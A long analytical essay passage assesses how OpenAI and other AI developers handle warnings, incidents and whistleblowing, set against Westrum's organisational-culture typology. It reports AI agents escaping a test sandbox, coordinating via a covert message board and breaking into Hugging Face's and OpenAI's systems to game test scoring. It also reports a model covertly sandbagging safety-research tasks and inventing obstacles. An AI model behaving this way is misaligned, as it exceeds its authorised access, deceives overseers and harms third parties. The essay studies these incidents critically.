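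The summary does not settle whether Altman misled the board. According to the summary, the old board's public statement accurately gave its reasons, so the directors evidently believed that he had not been candid. Bret Taylor, who chairs the new board, also said the review had concluded that the old board acted in good faith, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reported. But the directors could still have been mistaken, and the summary doesn't go through the disputed facts, such as what Altman said about the GPT-4 approvals.

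The review also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not lead to the dismissal. Taylor repeated this in reply to Toner's interview, without answering her specific claims. The finding is compatible with most of what Toner said, because directors who can't trust what their chief executive says about safety checks have a problem with him even if every product is safe. The finding fits less well with TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, which lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the dismissal.

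OpenAI did not publish the full report, and Toner and McCauley complained that employees could not read it either. The board had a decent reason to withhold it, since executives who feared retaliation might not have wanted Altman's supporters to read what they had told the lawyers. The board also created an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Still, an inquiry in Westrum's sense should help an organisation understand what went wrong, and most OpenAI employees learned little except that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had the board's full confidence. A page of findings on four or five disputed facts, with names omitted, would have been much more useful.

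### The staff letter

More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Taylor later said over 95 per cent of staff had asked for Altman's return. Many of them surely admired him. If a large share of the company had suffered under a vindictive boss, more people might have quietly welcomed his dismissal.

Toner thinks other motives explain much of the support. Staff heard early on that either Altman would return or the company would be destroyed. Some were about to make a lot of money from a tender offer, and others loved their teams and didn't want to lose their jobs. She said people who had had terrible experiences with Altman were afraid to oppose his return in case he won.

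A signature on the letter can be weak evidence of the signer's opinion of Altman. Sutskever had told the directors that dismissal was appropriate and had voted for it, but he signed three days later. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati signed first, although she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. By Toner's account, she "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. The directors had told the staff very little too, so most people signed without knowing the accusations.

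Employees could have signed this letter out of devotion, fear, or a wish to protect the value of their shares. It is stronger evidence of their bargaining power, because the directors gave way. Sutskever, who had helped to found the company and had worked there for almost eight years, said he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Since even he misjudged their mood, outsiders should be cautious about judging it.

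### Pressure to release on time

The board crisis mostly concerned relations among about a dozen powerful people. The two employees' warnings about monitoring, which House Democrats later raised with Altman, are better evidence of how the company handles ordinary bad news. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that the two had emailed top executives. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

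"Overruled" might be more accurate than the newspaper's "ignored", since the executives replied to the two employees with a reason. The warning reached people with the power to act on it, and nobody seems to have punished the employees for it, so this is not evidence of a pathological culture. But the executives answered a question about safety with a release date, so the good information flow seems to have served shipping products.

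It is also close to the dated example that David Robinson's complaint about haste lacked. The later attack on Hugging Face helped make it news, and whoever leaked the emails may have left out a later reply that promised a fix. The full email thread and a record of any changes to monitoring that spring would show whether the executives did anything besides reply.

Anonymous interviews from two years earlier describe similar pressure. In July 2024 The Verge recounted a Washington Post report in which unnamed staff complained of a rushed safety review before the release of GPT-4o. An OpenAI spokesperson said the launch "didn't cut corners". But another company representative, also unnamed, acknowledged that the company had squeezed the review into a single week and said, "This [was] just not the best way to do it." This partial admission by the company makes the complaint much stronger than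 most anonymous ones. The representative also said OpenAI was rethinking its whole approach, which would begin a global fix if it happened. But the 2026 emails suggest that the schedule still took priority.

### "The OpenAI Files"

In June 2025 two non-profit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", which they called the most comprehensive collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leaders and culture. It draws on legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, notes that the media had already reported much of this material.

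The concerns about OpenAI's leaders that Nolan describes all predate the Files. Murati's remark that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" and a similar remark by Sutskever come from an article by Karen Hao in The Atlantic. Leike's criticism comes from his own posts. A reader who has already counted these items has no reason to change the probability they assign to any culture. Original documents in the collection would add new evidence, so they are worth looking for first.

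Old reports can also seem to confirm each other when they are placed side by side. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and later helped to found Anthropic, described Altman's tactics as "psychological abuse". Toner said that the two executives who came to the board in 2023 used the same phrase. The match would be striking if the two pairs chose the phrase independently, but the quotations alone don't show whether they did. The phrase may have spread from one pair to the other, since Sutskever's memo included stories about both Amodeis, and he had heard at least the one about Daniela from Murati.

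The Files are still a useful index because they save a reader from searching years of news, but they are a poor basis for judging how common the problems were. The two groups were looking for concerns and wanted reforms, so they had no reason to collect cases in which a manager at OpenAI listened.

### Closed and divided safety teams

OpenAI's reorganisations are easier to establish than its executives' motives. It dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024 and the AGI Readiness team that autumn. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI also disbanded Preparedness, the team that worked out whether its models could cause a catastrophe and how to contain them, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied disbanding the team on 18 August, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and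 chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risks, so they disagree mainly about what to call the change.

Superalignment did long-term research and AGI Readiness gave advice, but Preparedness dealt with the kind of test result that can stop a release, so its fate matters most for warnings. Preparedness had already had unstable leadership. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave up running the team less than a year after taking over and announced that he was now "an intern". In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead it, and Altman said the hire would let him "sleep better tonight", according to TechCrunch. About five months later Scandinaro moved to other work.

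The engineer's faulty nerve-agent test shows what a company could lose by dividing such a team. Some of the ten tests that share its marking program might be about hacking. If one team runs all ten, it can fix them together. If biology and cybersecurity have separate owners, the biology lead may correct only her own test and never think to tell her colleague. Jain could connect the two, but only if someone tells her that the tests might share the fault.

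The Next Web also gives the case for the change. A central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, which Westrum would call encapsulation. A biology lead who sits with the engineers training the model could show them its bad answers in the afternoon and have them rerun the test by evening. But she would be in a difficult position if she later had to tell the same engineers that their model was not ready.

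So far the evidence slightly favours OpenAI. In early August, after the change, it slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold the company called critical, and in the autumn it cancelled a release that had failed its safety tests. People who could act on bad results were evidently still hearing about them. But the attack on Hugging Face had put the company under intense scrutiny, and OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. The new arrangement would face a harder test if a bad result came when scrutiny was low and a competitor's launch was a week away.

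### Other developers

The same trial produced little evidence about other companies. OpenAI's lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a former member of its safety staff, to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She had not worked at xAI as a safety researcher, so this is weak evidence. Altman testified that Musk, who founded xAI, was "fairly mercurial" and trusted only himself to make decisions that were not obvious to others. If true, this would be a bad sign for messengers at any company Musk runs, but Altman is a rival describing events from years before xAI existed.

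Anthropic appears in Sutskever's deposition mainly as a possible partner. He remembered a call on the weekend after Altman's dismissal in which Anthropic's leaders discussed merging with OpenAI and taking over its leadership. He also faulted Altman for not rejecting Dario Amodei's earlier demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman dismissed, though he admitted he did not know exactly what the demands were. These accounts suggest that Anthropic's founders could be ambitious, but they provide almost no evidence of how Anthropic treats an engineer who reports bad news.

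Much of the difference in evidence comes from who sued whom. Musk had helped found OpenAI, had a grievance and could pay for years of litigation, and his lawyers could demand memos and text messages that no journalist could have obtained alone. OpenAI was also the most famous company in the field, which made its disputes more newsworthy. This doesn't mean its executives behaved worse than those at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. If a court published a year of private messages between the leaders of any of these companies, some would probably look bad. The messages are useful for judging OpenAI, but ranking the five companies fairly would require similar records from the other four.

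## Incident reports and outside investigations

Courts and leaks expose what a company did not choose to reveal, but companies also publish their own accounts of failures. These accounts can help show where a company falls in the failure row of Westrum's table, which runs from scapegoating through "justice" to inquiry. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, led to two long reports, which readers can compare with each other and with what the press later found.

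In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on these models escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers and parts of OpenAI's own network. Nobody had told them to do this, and they seem to have done it to get a better score on the test.

### The warnings before the attack

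OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. By its account, staff saw signs of trouble on three occasions before the agents reached Hugging Face:

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been working alone left notes for one another. The team also saw agents on the internet when they had no permission to be there.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop.
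- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. One team had the information for about six weeks, but the people who decided to restart the tests did not have it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is harsher, saying that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet, though only part of the company did. The case is much like the near-miss over Iraq that nobody reported because it was nobody's job. The technical report comes close to the same diagnosis when it explains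 that this kind of model behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

The decision of 27 June may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to try to hack things, so the staff could have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working. If the tool raised, say, 50 similar alerts a month and all the others were harmless, the advice to carry on may have been reasonable. OpenAI has not published the number of alerts or the reasons the on-call staff gave. Still, the staff had worked out that the agents were moving around the network, which went beyond the test, and someone more senior should have heard about it.

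OpenAI has since reversed the default. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter OpenAI post from the same day, describes rules under which staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the person on call needed a reason to stop a test. A rule-oriented company could write the same rule, but it should help messengers at any company, because a junior engineer no longer has to persuade anyone that a delay is worth the money.

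OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered these tests. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim is probably a little optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what to look for.

The table matches OpenAI's actions to Westrum's six responses.

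| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Closest response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw the message board, but the news did not reach the leaders who later needed it | Encapsulation, perhaps by accident |
| 27 June | Traced the alert to a hacking test and let the test continue | Public relations, if staff explained the alert away as normal |
| 5–7 July | Repaired the service and resumed testing | Local fix |
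| 6 July | Told the maker of the software about a flaw the agents had used | Global fix, for that flaw |
| 20–25 July | Stopped the test everywhere and shut down the research model | Global fix |
| 26 August | Extended its monitoring and announced new rules for raising alarms | Global fix |
| 26 August | Published its findings alongside those of outside investigators | Inquiry, with gaps |

The first two rows fit badly because Westrum's list assumes that someone in charge receives a warning and decides what to do with it. At OpenAI, the early warnings seem not to have reached anyone in charge. The later rows fit better, but they cover the period after the agents had attacked another company, and an organisation can be good at learning from disasters but poor at noticing the small signs that come before them.

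### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI published its own. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

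The investigation was originally planned to last two days. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so the company invited them back. In their second, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again. At first they could read about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Eventually they could read about 1,300, covering the vast majority of the agents that had used the main message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers at some length.

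These return visits are among the better signs of inquiry in the episode, since a company that only wanted to advertise an independent assessment could have stopped after two days. Through the visits, METR also found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test, and mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Platformer admits in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that it had believed until then that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

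But the investigation was almost entirely about the agents, not the people in charge of them. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into its systems, and whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also left out the events of May and the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network after 13 July. The official period began on 26 June, one day before the alert, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. None of the seven questions was about the decision to let the test continue.

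The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike validated the report's key findings, but OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep experts' work confidential. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did but has to rely on OpenAI to learn how its staff acted.

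OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report.

METR's reliance on invitations is a subtler limit. In a footnote, METR writes that it was conscious that its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it suggests that a report by invited investigators may be gentler than one by investigators with a legal right of access. Staff inside the company also faced a risk, since OpenAI dismissed its technical contact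 for METR about five weeks later, in a dispute that Forlini describes.

### More about the models than the managers

Together, the two reports describe in detail what the agents did, down to which agent assigned work to the others, but they give much less detail about the people. OpenAI does not say which team saw the message board in May, whom that team told, or why nobody told those responsible for security.

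Some technical gaps also remain. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents, though METR's seven questions did cover their instructions. Hugging Face's report, published four weeks earlier, is a little shorter but includes lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's is almost entirely prose. Platformer notes that little is known about what the agents did after gaining control of part of OpenAI's research network in mid-July. OpenAI did reveal that the agents could read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

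The most important omission from OpenAI's August report became clear on 29 September, when The New York Times reported the emails in which executives answered two employees' warning about weak monitoring by citing the release schedule. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the two employees say the company added no security measures as a result. The August report treated the missing monitoring as a gap in coverage. The emails suggest that it was also a choice by people who knew about the gap and were thinking about a release date.

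The executives may have had better reasons than the emails show. They may have thought the closed test environment was secure enough without extra monitoring, which would have been a mistake but not a reckless one. An inquiry into causes would still have had to address the emails. OpenAI called its report technical and said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so it could later explain the decision publicly.

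The August report blamed no one. It did not name the on-call staff or suggest that they had broken a rule, which counts against a culture of scapegoating. But a blameless review that protects a junior engineer who made an honest mistake can also protect the executive who set the schedule. The usual remedy is to explain why each decision seemed sensible at the time without saying whose fault it was. OpenAI mostly left out both the blame and the explanation. Marcus, by contrast, called for the company to replace its management, which might be justified but would not by itself explain why a release date took priority over a warning about monitoring.

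OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter post of the same day says they "should have". Only the second wording admits a fault. Lawyers may have reviewed the report more carefully, or different people may have written the two texts, so the difference is weak evidence about OpenAI's culture.

According to The New York Times, OpenAI also at first dismissed reports from independent researchers who had found several security flaws. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's story, includes the company's reply. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said OpenAI took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns and acted promptly on flaws that outside researchers reported. He also acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster.

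### What OpenAI gave up

A company can easily say it has learned from an incident, so it helps to look at what it gives up to act on the lessons. After the attack, OpenAI paused an important stage of training on the models it was preparing for release and moved staff to security and alignment. On 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, though the company began training a significantly more powerful model two days later. It also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. *What Happened*, an otherwise scathing post on Mowshowitz's blog, says of the delay, "That one hurts a lot," and concedes that OpenAI was reporting the facts and making sacrifices to take precautions.

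In late September OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Outsiders rarely hear about cases like this, in which a bad test result reached people who could cancel a launch and they cancelled it.

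The cancelled launch is weaker evidence about OpenAI's information culture than it might seem. Releasing a model that strays beyond its authorised tasks would have been especially risky so soon after the attack on Hugging Face, and even a leader who disliked bad news would have seen that. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay probably lasted only weeks. A launch cancelled in a year without such an incident would be better evidence of the company's habits.

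OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November, is in some ways more impressive. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles when it was helping with safety research. To check, they gave it matched coding tasks and varied only the description of what the work was for. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as making AI more capable, and about 10 per cent when it was described as safety research. Its output did not mention that it was holding back. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

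This was embarrassing for a company that relies on its models to help make later models safe. OpenAI also reported that its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour, that the gap had grown during training and that it had not found the exact cause. A company concerned mainly with its image would have been tempted to delay the report until it had a solution.

OpenAI may also have had less flattering reasons to publish the report. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI argued that an open refusal would have been right for many of these tasks, so some readers probably thought well of the model. Few customers do safety research, so the commercial damage was presumably small. Publishing such results also helps OpenAI attract the researchers it wants to hire. But nobody outside the company seems to have been about to reveal the problem, so reputation management is a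 less convincing explanation here than for the shelved model. The report is good evidence that, in the autumn of 2026, at least one group at OpenAI could investigate an awkward finding and get it published. OpenAI also changed its monitoring of its own agents that autumn, after outside researchers tested the monitoring and found gaps.

Like the August reports, these findings are about things that models did, and they do not make any particular manager look bad. It may be easier to be candid about a model than about a colleague or a boss.

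### Whether anyone could have kept it quiet

A disclosure is most informative about a company's culture when the company could have stayed silent. OpenAI had little chance of keeping its part in the attack secret. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems in its own records. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly the next day. It deserves some credit for speed, but by then Hugging Face could probably have named it anyway.

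Pressure continued as executives at other AI companies demanded more details, and Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dodged journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July. The next day, OpenAI said it would publish a technical report. According to the AI Incident Database, researchers at Parse published their own reconstruction of the agents' activity in September, so outsiders could have worked out some of what happened without OpenAI's help.

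The message board in May and the decision of 27 June left no trace outside the company, so outsiders could not have found out about them. OpenAI could have written a shorter report that began on 8 July. Platformer stresses that no law required the company to publish this much detail, because AI is so lightly regulated in the United States. The law still had some influence. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena earlier in the week of the report, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Executives who expect investigators to read their company's internal messages have a good reason to publish their own account first.

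Suppose, for illustration, that 85 per cent of pathological companies, 90 per cent of bureaucratic ones and 95 per cent of generative ones would admit to an attack once the victim had their address. If the three cultures were equally likely beforehand, the admission would raise the probability of a generative culture only from 33 to 35 per cent. Suppose also that 10, 30 and 60 per cent respectively would reveal that their own staff had seen a warning and let the test continue. That disclosure alone would raise the probability from 33 to 60 per cent.

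The subpoena narrows the gap between the types' chances of making the disclosure. If it raised the chance to 30 per cent for a pathological company and 45 per cent for a bureaucratic one, the probability that OpenAI is generative would fall to 44 per cent. The omission of the executives' emails is further evidence against a generative culture. If 80 per cent of pathological companies that made this disclosure, 70 per cent of bureaucratic ones and 40 per cent of generative ones would leave such emails out, the probabilities become 30 per cent pathological, 40 per cent bureaucratic and 30 per cent generative. On these guesses, the omission slightly outweighs OpenAI's candour about June.

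OpenAI arguably deserves more credit than that, because it kept adding information after the August report. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page OpenAI has updated month by month, also covers other cases in which its models affected outside organisations. OpenAI explains there that it first understood the attack mainly as a security problem and later came to see it as a problem with how its models pursue difficult tasks. An inquiry should sometimes lead to a public change of diagnosis like this. A company that only wanted to close the matter could have patched the software and kept its first explanation.

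### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The Chinese summary of the New York Times story also names Google, and says the companies did not know about the attacks while they were happening.

The timing suggests that Anthropic went back through its own tests after seeing what had happened at OpenAI. If it did, that would be a global fix, and a better one than most, because a competitor's failure prompted it. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, expressed the right attitude in a reply on X that Platformer quotes. He wrote that no lab has a robust solution to these problems, and that whatever the severity of Anthropic's own incidents, the right response was "to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to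 us".

That statement, by an Anthropic employee, describes what the company should do and does not show what it did. To compare Anthropic's handling with OpenAI's, a reader would need the same facts: when staff first saw something odd, whom they told, whether anyone stopped the tests, and what changed afterwards. Axios gives none of these for Anthropic or Meta.

Disclosure was also easier for the companies that followed OpenAI. OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity, and a developer that admitted to something milder in August could benefit from the comparison. Anthropic had a further reason to be open, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and American law requires companies to warn investors about serious risks. A pathological company in the same position might well have disclosed too, so the fact that Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed something does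 little to distinguish their cultures from one another or from OpenAI's.

Neither account lists xAI among the companies that reported such an incident. Its models may have stayed within their limits, or xAI may have tested them less, watched them less closely or decided to say nothing. Only the first explanation would be reassuring. Platformer mentions a study in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Cheating on a test is much less serious than breaking into another company's servers, but the result makes it a little harder to believe that any developer has had no trouble.

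### Why more reports can look worse

The number of incidents a company reports is the number that occurred, multiplied by the share it noticed and by the share of those it published. Suppose company A's models escape their test environment 20 times in a year. Company A monitors nearly all its tests, notices 16 of the escapes and publishes 12. Company B's models escape 40 times, but it monitors few of its tests, notices four escapes and publishes one. A newspaper that counted published incidents would make B look 12 times safer than A, although B's models escaped twice as often.

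According to the Chinese summary, OpenAI has had more incidents of worrying behaviour than any other developer, including more than a dozen in which its systems did things such as trying to break into organisations without instructions, hiding their mistakes or inventing data. Some of that may reflect how hard OpenAI has looked. After the attack it searched the records of millions of past runs with improved monitors, and a search on that scale would probably find something at any of its competitors. Its new monitoring should also find more incidents in future even if its models behave no worse, just as British Airways' incident count rose when its crews began to report more.

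But a high count can also mean that a company has more problems. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that the problem was partly particular to OpenAI, which he accused of poor security and careless training, though he thought other companies were not much better. Experts also regarded some of OpenAI's cases as the most troubling, and how hard a company searches affects the number of cases it finds more than their severity. In the hospital study of complaints, severity was also a better guide than the number of complaints.

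Punishing the company with the longest list of incidents would discourage the others from looking for theirs. A fairer measure would be the share of its serious incidents that a developer found and reported before anyone outside complained. OpenAI's record is mixed. Its own staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was quietly doing worse work on safety research, but Hugging Face discovered and announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

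## Reporting policies, outside ratings and embedded assessors

Besides reports on particular incidents, developers write whistleblowing policies, which are general rules for what should happen when an employee reports a problem. These policies are easier to compare than incidents, and two non-profits now rate them.

### What the policies offer

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their policies for staff who want to report a danger, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have described theirs without publishing them in full. The table draws on OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, learned much of what it knows about the unpublished policies from the companies' answers to its survey.

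| Developer | People covered | Anonymous channel | Reports to outsiders | Published numbers and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, interns and contractors; former staff only in the EU | Yes, and the company can reply | Protected if made to authorities; to the media only in the EU, in limited cases | None |
| Anthropic | Staff and board members, and apparently research partners | Yes | Staff may go to authorities; no stated protection for going to the media | None |
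| Google DeepMind | Current and former staff, contractors and suppliers, by its own account | Yes, by its own account | Broad protection, by its own account | None |
| Meta | Current and former staff, contractors and suppliers, by its own account | Yes, with another planned for AI risks | Staff may go to authorities; no stated protection for going to the media | None |
| xAI | Employees, with few public details | Unclear | Staff may tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety | None |

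OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from what it calls AI safety concerns. If someone reports fraud or harassment, the company aims to reply within two business days, appoints an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. If someone reports a safety concern, such as a gap in testing, the compliance team consults experts to find out whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. It may then take the concern to senior leaders or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

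That is partly sensible, since a compliance officer can establish who falsified an invoice but probably can't judge a nerve-agent test. But a review of this kind can end as soon as the right people have the facts, even if they then do nothing. The policy lists weak monitoring as an example of a safety concern, and two employees warned executives about it before the attack on Hugging Face. If they had used the formal channel, the compliance team could have closed the case by concluding that senior people had made an informed business decision.

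The policy's examples of misconduct include using unapproved communication channels and giving confidential information to third parties without permission. The three safety researchers dismissed in October 2026, whose disappearing messages on Signal reportedly worried OpenAI, therefore had a published rule to go by. This only slightly supports OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear, because the document does not list the approved channels or explain what staff may tell an evaluator such as METR.

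Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company's models need, and leaves other misconduct to unpublished policies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, describes the original reporting process in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and reports about Kaplan went to the company's president.

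Bullock and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that if legal protection depended on a breach of company policy, companies would have a reason to keep their policies weak. Tying Anthropic's reporting policy to its own safety rules can create a similar incentive. When the company dropped its commitment to pause under certain conditions, a decision Shaya Zarkesh later criticised, staff could no longer report a breach of that commitment.

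No developer publishes how many reports it receives, or what happened to them or to the people who made them. Such disclosure is more common in other industries. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2024 study in which 54 per cent of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases. It also cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experience of British Airways and suggests that very few reports at a developer would not be a good sign.

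### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, made some of these arrangements compulsory. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a developer must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company is breaking the law's rules on frontier AI. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and it may not retaliate against covered employees who take such information to the authorities. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the law also requires quarterly reports to officers and directors and a yearly notice to staff about their rights.

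Covered employees are, roughly, those whose job is to deal with critical safety risks. The engineer who found the faulty nerve-agent test would probably qualify. She could report the fault anonymously, get monthly updates on the company's response, and go to the state's attorney general if she thought the company was doing too little. The law would not protect her if she went to a newspaper, nor would it help a colleague who objected to advertising or erotica.

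California already had a general law against punishing employees who report lawbreaking, as Bullock and Arnold point out. SB 53 matters mainly because it protects employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. The lack of such protection was one of the complaints in the Right to Warn letter.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* explains that it would make restrictive nondisclosure agreements unenforceable against people who report AI risks in good faith. Whistleblowers could also take their claims to open federal court instead of private arbitration and win double back pay. The bill was still before Congress in mid-2026.

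A practice is weaker evidence of a company's culture once the law requires it. Suppose that, with no law, 20 per cent of pathological companies and 80 per cent of generative ones would set up an anonymous reporting channel. A generative company would then be four times as likely as a pathological one to have a channel. Once the law requires a channel, nearly every company of either type will have one, and the ratio falls close to 1. After that, only exceeding the requirement or violating it is still much evidence of a company's culture.

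OpenAI goes beyond the law in some ways. It seems to let all its staff use the anonymous line for safety concerns, and after some kinds of investigation it may check 30 to 45 days later whether the person who raised the concern has suffered retaliation. But AIWI found no commitment in the policy to the monthly updates, the quarterly reports or the yearly notice. OpenAI may do all of these anyway, but employees couldn't tell that from the policy.

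AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first major AI company to publish a policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. This is a little generous, because Anthropic published in December 2025, only weeks before SB 53 took effect. The law does not require publication, so Anthropic did choose to publish, but the European Union's code of practice for AI also gives publication as an example of a healthy risk culture.

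Lobbying may be better evidence of what leaders want than compliance is. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Anthropic, however, publicly endorsed SB 53 before it became law. The Information also reported that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their policies. Such a hostile response to a mild request would be real evidence about the company's leaders if the company were named.

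### How the ratings work

The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on 37 indicators, and a panel of seven experts uses it to give companies letter grades. Three of the four indicators in the governance section concern whistleblowing. For one of them, the institute's staff score the quality of each company's policy on 29 items, from 0 to 10, and give 0 where they find no information. AIWI makes a simpler assessment of how much of the policy and its results the public can see.

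| Developer | Overall grade, July 2026 | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Full policy public, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 5.7 | No |
| OpenAI | C | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | 5.6 | No |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 4.7 | No |
| xAI | F | F | 1.0 | No |

The last column dates from June 2026. AIWI either had not updated its entry for Anthropic or does not count a partial policy. No developer had reached AIWI's higher level, which is for companies that publish evidence of how well their system works.

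The top three policy scores are too close to rank. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous reporting that allows replies, although OpenAI's policy offers this and the institute had given it 10 for the same item a year earlier. This looks like a mistake, and correcting it would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to about 5.6. The two raters also disagree about whether OpenAI's policy has a separate route for complaints about senior executives. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for this, while AIWI could not find such a route in the policy.

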